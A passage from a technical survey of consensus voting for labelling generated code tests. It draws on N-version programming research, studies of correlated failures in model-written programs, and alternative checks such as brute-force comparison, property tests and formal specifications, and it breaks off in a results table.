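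Small error rates matter much more under this rule. If a program is right on 98 percent of inputs and its mistakes fall at random, it gets all 50 inputs right only 36 percent of the time. Of 16 such programs, about six would agree on all of them, well short of the ten needed. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on unusual inputs, so the loss is probably smaller. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) calls strict agreement brittle because a difference on one edge case can split a majority of valid programs.

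The stricter rule guarantees that at least one program produces all the expected outputs, but voting separately on each input does not. If a statement has two reasonable readings and the programs divide almost evenly between them, one reading might win on some inputs and the other on the rest. A solver that followed either reading consistently would then fail some of the tests.

*X-Coder*, from January 2026, votes on each input and also selects a reference program. It weights the inputs by size, from 1 for the smallest quarter to 4 for the largest, and randomly splits them into two halves. The program that matches the most voted outputs by weight on one half becomes the candidate. The strict version of the procedure discards the task unless the candidate also has the highest unweighted accuracy on the other half, while the main description only requires a competitive score there. This second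 check can catch a program that did well by luck, but not a mistake shared by most of the programs, because the same vote supplied the expected outputs for both halves.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. For 200,000 tasks, models wrote 1.6 million solutions, and the system ran programs about 24 million times. The selected solutions seem to be better training material. In a comparison on 64,000 tasks, a model trained to imitate them scored 53.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0 percent for one trained on unselected solutions.

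### How often the voted output is right

The *X-Coder* researchers measured the accuracy of the vote much as they had measured their reference programs, on 500 TACO tasks with 20 trusted tests each. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote 4, 8 or 16 solutions per task. The table gives the share of voted outputs that matched the known ones:

| Source of the task | 4 solutions | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
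|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 94.75% | 95.00% | 96.61% |
| CodeChef | 92.80% | 92.80% | 92.80% |
| Codeforces | 94.44% | 94.81% | 95.06% |
| All 500 tasks | 94.39% | 94.73% | 95.13% |

With eight solutions, 5.27 percent of the voted outputs were wrong, or about 527 out of 10,000. Increasing the number of solutions from 4 to 16 removed only about an eighth of the errors, far less than it would if the mistakes were independent. The differences between sources are weak evidence because the averages imply that about 416 of the tasks came from Codeforces, 59 from AtCoder and only 25 from CodeChef.

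The true error rate may be higher. In a second experiment on 500 TACO tasks, four DeepSeek-R1 solutions produced the right output 89.91 percent of the time instead of 94.39 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Two solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B, another open model, reached 92.55 percent, and four from each reached 92.94 percent.

*rStar-Coder* reports 96.8 percent accuracy on 3,150 inputs from 64 expert-written problems, judged against the outputs of reference solutions. When GPT-4o wrote the inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7 percent were right. The comparison strongly favours running programs over predicting their outputs, although different models did the two jobs. The 96.8 percent is less precise than the number of inputs suggests, because each problem has about 49 inputs, and getting every input wrong on just two problems would account for nearly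 all the errors. The check also used a majority vote, apparently on each input separately, so it doesn't show how accurate the outputs are after the stricter rule removes problems with weak agreement.

All of these problems came with established solutions, and their statements were probably clearer than those a model writes. In the audit of *X-Coder*'s model-written tasks, most of the wrong expected outputs were empty, apparently because the programs had all printed nothing and so agreed on a wrong answer.

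Because *X-Coder* gives partial credit, one wrong expected output lowers a correct program's score rather than failing it. The paper adds that all eight attempts at a task face the same tests, so an error that affects all attempts equally partly cancels when training compares them. However, a wrong expected output usually affects them unequally, because it takes credit from correct programs and gives it to programs that make the same mistake as the majority. *X-Coder* acknowledges that such errors remain.

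### Choosing the inputs

A vote can fail because of its inputs even when most of the programs are right. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) compared several ways of choosing one program from 50 candidates, using three Gemini models. One method discarded any program that crashed on any generated input, then picked from the largest group with identical outputs. It chose a correct program for 44 to 77 percent of HumanEval+ problems, while taking the first valid program without a vote succeeded on 91 to 97 percent. A correct program may crash on an input that the problem statement rules out, so one bad input can eliminate every correct candidate.

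Three more lenient methods, which kept a program's other outputs after a crash, chose a correct program for about 92 to 99 percent of the problems. The differences among them were small, and the choice of inputs mattered more. In one setting with Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was about 86 percent when the methods used only the examples in the problem statement. It rose to about 97 percent when a model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote inputs of each kind. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the methods chose a correct program, not how often expected outputs were correct, but a labelling system that requires agreement on the whole set could have the same problem.

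*rStar-Coder* reduces this risk by having GPT-4o write two functions for each problem. One generates inputs of a chosen size, up to 100,000 items, and the other checks that an input meets the stated limits. In a test on 150,000 problems, a model trained on data built with these inputs scored 44.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 42.9 percent when GPT-4o wrote the inputs directly.

Agreement alone is a poor guide to the quality of inputs, because selecting for it can favour less accurate tests. *X-Coder* compared inputs written directly by a model with inputs from generator programs. Solutions agreed less often on the inputs from generator programs (78.8 percent, compared with 82.0), but known correct solutions passed more of the resulting tests (87.9 percent, compared with 77.4).

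### Problems with several right outputs

Some problems have more than one right output. If a task asks for any two numbers in [1, 2, 3, 4] that add up to 5, both [1, 4] and [2, 3] are right. Correct programs may therefore return different values, and a vote can't distinguish these differences from errors. Programming contests grade such problems with a special judge, a program that checks whether an answer meets the conditions instead of comparing it with a stored value.

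Ma and colleagues discard these cases when they build tests for problems that have none. The programs that vote are existing solutions labelled as correct, not new attempts by a model. They keep an input only if a large fraction of these solutions return the same output, but they don't give the value of this "high agreement threshold". They explain that lower agreement often comes from special-judge problems or from solutions wrongly labelled as correct.

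Discarding such a problem loses a potentially useful task, but keeping it can be worse. If most programs search the list from left to right and return [1, 4], the vote passes the threshold and the test rejects a solver that correctly answers [2, 3]. A higher threshold doesn't help if nearly all the programs search in the same order.

### Hard problems

Hard problems also produce disagreement, because fewer programs are right and the wrong ones may give different outputs. The next table shows how strongly a threshold can favour easier problems. It assumes 16 independent programs and gives the chance that enough of them are right on every input to meet the threshold, which takes at least ten programs at 60 percent and seven at 40 percent.

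| Chance that one program is fully right | Kept at 60% | Kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | over 99% |
| 60% | 53% | 94% |
| 40% | 6% | 47% |
| 30% | 1% | 18% |

A problem the model usually solves nearly always survives, while one it solves 40 percent of the time rarely passes the higher threshold. The surviving set is therefore easier than the original, at least for the model that wrote the programs.

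*rStar-Coder* lowers its threshold to 40 percent for new problems based on Codeforces problems rated above 1600, to keep more of the hard ones. Seven of 16 programs are then enough, which is less than a majority, so two groups of seven could each meet the threshold with different outputs. The paper doesn't report how accurate the expected outputs are for these problems.

*rStar-Coder* kept 380,560 of about 1.57 million new problems, or 24 percent. Difficulty explains only part of the loss, since some of the problems were unsolvable. The share kept was 7 percent both for problems based on the International Olympiad in Informatics and for those based on LeetCode, which are generally much easier. It was 34 percent for problems based on the USA Computing Olympiad.

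Losing these problems matters less when a strong model writes the solutions and a weaker one is trained on the problems that remain. *rStar-Coder* used a 32-billion-parameter model to write the solutions and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, for which many of the remaining problems were still hard. When the same model writes the solutions and is then trained, the filter removes many of the problems that the model can't yet solve reliably, including some it could have learned the most from.

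### Training a model on its own votes

Launer and colleagues tested that case with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The model wrote 32 or 128 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, and the benchmark supplied test inputs but not the expected outputs. A program scored 1 if its outputs matched the consensus on every input and 0 otherwise. Depending on the version, the consensus was either the most common output for each input or the full set of outputs from the program that agreed most with the rest.

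| | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8% | 48.9% |
| Vote on each input, 128 programs | 36.8% | 46.6% |
| Outputs of one program, 128 programs | 36.9% | 45.0% |

The two versions did about equally well. In a separate test on problems left out of training, single-attempt accuracy rose from 31.6 to about 34.5 percent. These gains are uncertain because most of the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points.

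Choosing a program by vote from 64 attempts gave 41.2 percent accuracy before training and did no better afterward. The model had apparently learned to produce in one attempt some of the answers that previously required a vote, but had not learned to solve new problems. Launer and colleagues attribute this limit to the model's wrong programs, which often agreed with one another and so earned the reward.

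## Why independently written programs fail on the same inputs

A vote among programs works well only if they fail on different inputs. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, all N versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them return. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, credit Charles Babbage with probably the first proposal of this kind, which was to have two human "computers" do the same calculation. Airbus used separately written versions in the flight software of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements.

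The main argument for the technique is that independent failures rarely coincide. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. Some advocates also wanted to use two versions in testing, as with Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, and to assume the output was right whenever the versions agreed. Consensus labelling relies on the same assumption.

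### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Graduate students and final-year undergraduates wrote 27 versions of one program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system. It took up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Counting intermediate results, it produced 241 values for each input.

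The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 inputs with their expected outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set of 200 for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 versions on a million new random inputs. A version counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million tests for an earlier experiment.

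Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such inputs. The actual number was ten times as high, 100 standard deviations above the expected value. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

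Programs failed on the same inputs even when their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the rest of the code differed. The first version failed on every input where the second did.

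Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures for this program, but didn't claim that the result would hold for every program. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it was useless.

### What the defenders objected to

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students rejected even this. Knight and Leveson quote the group's objections at length and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their account is partisan, but it makes the disagreement fairly clear.

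The critics argued that a better development process would have removed most of the faults. They described the programs as classroom exercises, written from a six-page specification and accepted after only 200 tests. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, and that these programs were more reliable than those from any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that the UCLA study should have measured how often versions fail on the same input, because a vote compares outputs. The UCLA papers didn't report that. Versions can fail together because of different faults, and in Knight and Leveson's own experiment many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated,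 sometimes in unrelated parts of the program. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

A later experiment led by NASA supports them. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs, which ran on 921,000 inputs, and the failures were again not independent. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

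Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if several versions make *similar* errors at the same time. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority and the system can detect the error. Knight and Leveson answered that a flight system that produces no output has also failed. Joseph's objection is stronger for consensus labelling than it was for aircraft, because a system that labels tests can discard the input and generate another. Some programs that fail on the same input return different wrong values, so counts of coincident failures overstate how often a vote would produce a wrong expected output.

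### Hard inputs are enough

It might seem that programmers who never communicate must fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they don't. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two versions come from separate programmers, the chance that both fail on x is t(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, the chance that both fail is the mean of t², and by the definition of variance

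P(both fail) = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The first term is the rate of coincident failures we would expect if the programs failed independently. The second is zero only if every input that comes up in use is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty among these inputs makes coincident failures more common than that rate, even if no programmer has influenced another.

Eckhardt and Lee compare these shared failures to tossing two coins. Suppose both coins land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25 percent of the time. The actual figure is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 26 percent, because tails on one coin makes the 0.6 condition more likely, and therefore tails on the other coin too.

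The effect is much larger when nearly all failures fall on a few inputs. In the task of finding the second-largest value, suppose that 20 percent of programs overlook ties and the rest are correct. As before, about 1.5 percent of random lists have a tie for the largest value, so a random program fails on 0.3 percent of lists. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 9 lists in a million. They actually fail together on 0.2² = 4 percent of the tied lists, which is 600 lists in a million, or 67 times as many.

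Low failure rates are not evidence that programs fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10 percent of the versions to fail. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of the whole system below one in a billion, but it takes 17 because some inputs are harder than others.

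If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on it. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs with t(x) above 0.5, plus half the share at exactly 0.5. This may be why extra solutions removed so few of the wrong voted outputs in the *X-Coder* tests. The limit assumes that the vote is always wrong when most versions fail. A system that accepts the most common output can do better if the wrong programs disagree with one another.

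### A problem that every program misreads

Shared misreadings are the extreme case, with t(x) = 1. Take again the five programs that are each right 80 percent of the time, for which independent mistakes gave a right majority 94.2 percent of the time. Now suppose that all five misread 10 percent of the problems and make independent mistakes on the rest. To be right 80 percent of the time overall, each program must be right on 0.8/0.9, or 88.9 percent, of the problems that it reads correctly. On those problems a majority is right with probability

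10 × 0.889³ × 0.111² + 5 × 0.889⁴ × 0.111 + 0.889⁵ = 0.988

and over all the problems it is right 0.9 × 0.988 = 89.0 percent of the time. The vote still improves on a single program, but its error rate is 11.0 percent, nearly twice the 5.8 percent that independence predicts. Even a thousand programs couldn't get it below 10 percent.

Requiring stronger agreement makes matters worse here. Assume that wrong programs all return the same wrong value, and that the system keeps a problem only if all five programs agree:

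| | Independent mistakes | 10% of problems misread by all |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a simple majority | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Problems kept when all five must agree | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong among those kept | 0.1% | 16.7% |

When the programs share misreadings, requiring them all to agree discards many problems that they read correctly and keeps every one that they misread. The agreement rate does not reveal this. If the mistakes were independent, unanimity would be nearly proof of a right answer.

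### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from one population, so the same inputs are hard for everybody. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), where different versions can come from different development methods. If t_A(x) and t_B(x) are the failure chances under methods A and B, then for one version of each

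P(both fail) = (mean of t_A) × (mean of t_B) + covariance of t_A and t_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. It is zero if difficulty under one method is unrelated to difficulty under the other, and the versions then fail together only as often as they would if their failures were independent.

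For example, suppose half the test lists contain ties and the other half contain only negative numbers. Method A's programs fail on 30 percent of the lists with ties and 10 percent of the negative ones. Method B's programs do the reverse. Every program fails on an average of 20 percent of all lists, so independence predicts that two programs both fail on 4 percent. Two programs from method A both fail on (0.3² + 0.1²)/2, or 5 percent. A program from method A and one from method B both fail on 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent, which is lower than independence predicts.

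*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on both models, says the covariance probably isn't negative, but adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result would then be the worst case. This means that mixing two methods that are equally prone to coincident failures can't do worse than using one of them twice. Adding a bad method to a good one may still do harm.

### Programs written by language models

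Language models remove the main cost of N-version programming, which is paying several teams. They may also reduce the variety, since one model can write all the versions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured this on 224 contest-style problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination, giving up to 900 programs per problem. As in the 1986 experiment, programs had to pass a few basic tests to be included in the comparison, and about 41 percent failed.

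For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of shared failures with what chance would predict. If a problem has T tests and the two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of them, the expected overlap is F₁F₂/T. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures on average. If they fail the same three tests, their overlap of three is 3.0 standard deviations above that average.

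Across all pairs, the excess of shared failures over chance averaged 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. This comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so it can't show whether programs fail together because the models reason similarly or because some tests would be hard for anyone. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, either cause is enough to make a vote among the programs less reliable.

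Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes and measured how much of the possible gain each vote achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it didn't help. A program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test.

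| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. At an effectiveness of 0.44, that gain of 0.03 implies that five programs would have reached roughly 0.95 if they had failed independently. The 0.88 may leave out the edge cases, since only about 68 percent of the programs that remained after screening passed every test.

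Programs with different code can still fail on the same inputs. In C++, solutions from different models scored 0.55 on a code similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 for solutions from the same model. But solutions from different models shared far more failures than would be expected by chance. The researchers examined faulty programs by hand and found that even different patterns of failure often had the same underlying cause. A prompt asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to how often programs failed together.

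The study excluded problems that most models solved or most models failed, and its models were mostly small or no longer new. Its problem statements were also more precise than a model-written statement is likely to be. Less precise statements would probably lead to more shared misreadings.

### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification and stronger programmers. The programmers were five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model run commands and revise its own work. The agents ran 23 models and wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust, producing 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

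Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Failures among the other 21 again coincided more often than they would if they were independent, on 429 inputs instead of about 115. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students. The two ratios don't fairly show which group was more independent, because each depends on how often the individual programs fail.

Most of the failing programs shared one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit in a circle of radius 2.

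The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 65 percent of pairs from the same agent and 55 percent of pairs from different agents, so changing the agent made identical failures only a little less common.

Another fault came from the specification, which allows a program to measure an angle directly or to measure the angle on the other side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they disagree in borderline cases because the task's rule for comparing numbers has limited precision. Both choices were reasonable, but a program counted as wrong if its choice differed from the reference program's. The students in 1986 had made a similar mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles.

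Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. But much of this result follows from the number of perfect programs. A group with at least two perfect programs can't fail, and such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that never failed. Of the other 7,000 groups, 22 percent never failed.

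The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no voting group failed more than 419 times. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures. Voting evidently removed the faults found in only one program but had little effect on shared ones.

### Whether correlated versions are worth having

In 1997 Les Hatton argued that versions that often fail together can still outvote enough individual mistakes to justify their cost, a practical point he thought the dispute over independence had obscured. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) describe it in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, his main claim compares voting among three versions of ordinary quality with spending the same effort on one version written with exceptional care. Hatton expected the three ordinary versions to be more reliable, and their advantage to grow as the required reliability rose.

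Knight and Leveson's own data support the first part. On average, a vote among three of their versions failed 19 times less often than a single version, so voting removed about 95 percent of failures. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often, removing 99.8 percent. The difference is critical for an aircraft that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, but it matters much less for a training system, which can tolerate some wrong expected outputs.

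Littlewood and colleagues doubted the second part. When they removed the worst versions from the 1986 data one at a time, to imitate a better development process, the advantage of voting fell from 19 to 7 and then rose, at one point reaching 92. In the NASA experiment, voting tended to help less when the versions were more reliable. In the four conditions where single versions failed least, the vote failed only two to five times less often than a single version. They accepted that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and concluded that nobody could tell in advance which pattern a new project would follow.

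With language models, extra versions cost little, but so does switching to a better model. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, moving from one program to a vote among five removed about a quarter of the failures. The differences between models were much larger. The strongest, GPT-OSS, wrote fully correct programs 80 percent of the time, while the weakest did so less than 30 percent of the time. A developer who can afford either five programs from a weak model or one from a strong model should probably use the strong model.

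### What mixing models gains

Mixing models is the nearest equivalent to Littlewood and Miller's different methods, and it helps more than mixing languages or prompts. Mixing models raised effectiveness from 0.24 to 0.44 in Nogueira and colleagues' votes among five programs. The *X-Coder* votes on expected outputs were also more accurate with two models than with one.

How often programs fail on the same inputs also depends on which models wrote them. The least correlated pair in Nogueira and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, shared failures at 0.80 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, perhaps because they avoid the simple mistakes that weaker models share.

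Higher effectiveness doesn't guarantee a more reliable vote, however. Five programs from the same model reached an average reliability of 0.94 in that study, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This is probably because more of the strong models' programs passed the screening, so those models made up more of the same-model groups. Adding weaker programs can also make a vote less reliable than the strongest program alone, even if their failures are independent. If one program is right 95 percent of the time and two others are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority of the three is right only 88.9 percent of the time.

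Mixing models also doesn't fix faults in the task statement they all read. If the statement asks for the second-largest value but omits the word "distinct", programs from any number of models may agree on a reading that the statement's writer didn't intend.

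## Checking a reference program against something other than itself

Programs written from the same problem statement can share a mistake, and a vote among them then confirms it. A developer can instead compare the reference program with something of a different kind, such as a slower program, a list of required properties, a formal specification or a person's judgement. Each can catch mistakes that a vote would miss, but each must itself be correct.

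### A slow program and a fast one

A brute-force solution follows the definition of the task directly, usually by trying every possibility. It is too slow for large inputs, but its simplicity leaves less room for error. A number is the second largest distinct value in a list if exactly one distinct value is larger, so a brute-force version is:

```python
def slow(xs):
    for x in xs:
        if len({y for y in xs if y > x}) == 1:
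            return x
```

A system can run this program and the reference, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, on every small input. There are 155 lists of one to three whole numbers from −2 to 2, and 140 of them contain at least two distinct values. The two programs disagree on 30 of those 140 lists, all of which repeat their largest value. Trying every small list is certain to expose this fault, which a small set of random lists can easily miss.

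*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) checks new contest problems by comparing a fast reference solution with a brute-force one. A language model changes the conditions of an existing problem, then writes the new statement and both solutions. The system generates inputs, including small ones that cover every combination, and removes any that break the stated limits. It keeps the problem only if the two solutions give consistent answers on every input that the brute-force solution can finish in time.

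The comparison removed 27 percent of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86 to 94 percent. If the 27 percent is of all the problems, which fits the other two figures, then out of every 100 problems the check removed about 10 of the 14 with wrong references and 17 of the 86 with correct ones. A correct reference can fail the check because the brute-force solution is wrong or too many other parts, such as the input generator, are faulty. The check also discards good problems whose reference is wrong. About 4.2 percent of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them, and Zhou and colleagues would like to find a way to keep these for training.

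The comparison works best against mistakes in a clever algorithm, because a brute-force solution doesn't use the same shortcut. It is much weaker against a misread statement. Another natural brute-force solution removes the largest item and returns the largest of the rest:

```python
def slow2(xs):
    rest = list(xs)
    rest.remove(max(rest))
    return max(rest)
```

Python's `remove` deletes only one copy, so this program returns 5 for [3, 5, 5]. It agrees with `sorted(xs)[-2]` on all 140 lists, so the faulty reference passes. The comparison can also miss faults that appear only on large inputs, such as a total that exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, because the brute-force solution may not finish on those inputs.

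*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a pipeline for generated contest problems that runs generated solutions on reference tests and known-correct solutions on generated tests. The second check can expose a wrong expected output, but for a newly invented problem, someone or something must first establish that a solution is correct.

### Properties that every right answer has

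A system can also check an output without computing the answer a second time. For example, a correctly sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original, each the same number of times. Checking only the order is not enough, because an empty list would pass.

If r is the second largest distinct value in a list, then:

1. r is in the list.
2. r is smaller than the largest item.
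3. No item lies strictly between r and the largest item.

On [3, 5, 5], the reference program returns 5, which violates the second property. Checking the properties is fast, so it also works on lists too long for the brute-force solution. Together the three properties determine the answer, but some wrong answers would pass a check of only one or two.

Properties are especially useful when a task has several right answers. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a contest problem asks for any two perpendicular line segments of at least a given length that fit inside a rectangle. A special judge, or checker, can measure the segments. To build one, their system has a model write three candidate checkers and 40 sample answers with verdicts, then keeps the checker that agrees with the most verdicts. The same model writes both the checkers and the verdicts, so if it misunderstands the problem,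 the system may choose a checker with the same misunderstanding.

### Outputs on related inputs

Sometimes it is easier to say how an answer should change than what it should be. Shuffling a list or repeating an item shouldn't change the list's second largest distinct value, and adding 10 to every item should raise that value by 10. Testers call these checks metamorphic tests.

`sorted(xs)[-2]` returns 3 for [3, 5] but 5 for [3, 5, 5], so repeating an item exposes the fault. The table shows the results of applying the properties and relations to this program and two other wrong ones. The second starts its search from 0, and the third returns the smallest item.

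| Check | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Search from 0 | `min(xs)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the list | passes | fails | passes |
| It is smaller than the largest item | fails | fails | passes |
| No item lies between the two | passes | passes | fails |
| Shuffling changes nothing | passes | passes | passes |
| Repeating an item changes nothing | fails | passes | passes |
| Adding 10 to each item adds 10 | passes | fails | passes |

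`min(xs)` satisfies all three relations because the smallest item changes in the same way as the second largest distinct value. Checking relations can therefore catch errors in a program, but it rarely shows that the program is correct.

These relations also depend on a correct understanding of the task. If the writer wanted ties counted separately, repeating the largest item should change the answer, and the check would reject a correct program. A model that overlooked ties when writing the program may well omit this relation or get it wrong. But a person can review the relation easily, because "repeating an item must not change the answer" states in one line an assumption that might take much longer to notice in code.

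### From a program to its specification

Formal verification can establish that a property holds for every permitted input, whereas tests check it only on particular inputs. A formal specification consists of a precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which relates each input to its acceptable outputs. A programmer or model writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a verifier checks the proof mechanically.

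For the second-largest task, the precondition is that the list contains at least two distinct values, and the postcondition consists of the three properties above. No valid proof exists for `sorted(xs)[-2]`, because it fails on [3, 5, 5]. If the second property said "no larger than" instead of "smaller than", both that program and `max(xs)` would meet the specification on every permitted list. A proof establishes that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to check that the specification expresses the intended task.

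*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) shows how often that can go wrong. The benchmark has 1,006 problems from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each comes with an English description, a formal specification, a Rust program that the site accepted, and a proof that the verifier Verus accepted. Experts wrote the first 91 by hand, and a coding agent produced most of the rest under expert review.

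To produce tests for each problem, a model wrote an input generator and a proof that every input it generated satisfied the precondition, which prevents tests on inputs outside the specified range. The verified program then computed the expected outputs, for an average of 246 tests per problem.

Xie and colleagues also tested the specifications by pairing valid inputs with wrong outputs. Some wrong outputs came from deliberately broken versions of each program, and others from altering right outputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. To check them, they used Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an output. The tool worked for 854 of the specifications, and 60 of those specifications accepted wrong outputs.

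One specification, for LeetCode 34, asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [-1, -1] if the number is absent. It accepted [-9, -8] because nothing required each position to be either −1 or non-negative. Xie and colleagues added that condition. The original program was correct, but a program that returned nonsense positions could also have been proved to meet the old specification.

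In total, they corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1 percent. Another faulty specification was for a problem about using up given amounts of tomato and cheese in two kinds of burger. It accepted an empty answer, meaning that no solution exists, even when one did. The original condition required only that a solution exist if the answer was non-empty. The corrected version also requires the answer to be non-empty if a solution exists.

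Models are also much worse at writing specifications than programs. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models tested, wrote a correct program for 97.5 percent of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2 percent. Given both a correct program and its specification, it completed the proof on the first attempt 13.8 percent of the time. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate for proofs rose from 14.5 percent after one round of repair with the verifier's error messages to 48.5 percent after ten. Newer models may do better, but the method excludes many tasks. The researchers had to leave out problems that needed decimal arithmetic or complex data structures, and gave up on 354 others because they couldn't complete a proof in the time allowed.

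### Self-play with proofs

A training system can use the specification as the task. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a formal specification, the solver writes a program and a proof, and Verus checks them. The system needs no reference program or expected outputs.

The system starts with 274 existing specifications. The solver attempts each one ten times, and the system labels the task easy, medium, hard or impossible based on the share of attempts Verus accepts. The proposer then sees labelled examples and writes new specifications of a requested difficulty. Only 47.7 percent of its distinct proposals were well formed enough to use. The solver trains on at most one accepted solution per task, and the cycle repeats.

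Wilf and colleagues don't penalise rejected solutions, because Verus can reject a correct program whose proof is incomplete. They tested the method with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters on two sets of problems that weren't in the training data:

| Method | MBPP, one attempt | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with prompting only | 6.5% | 7.2% |
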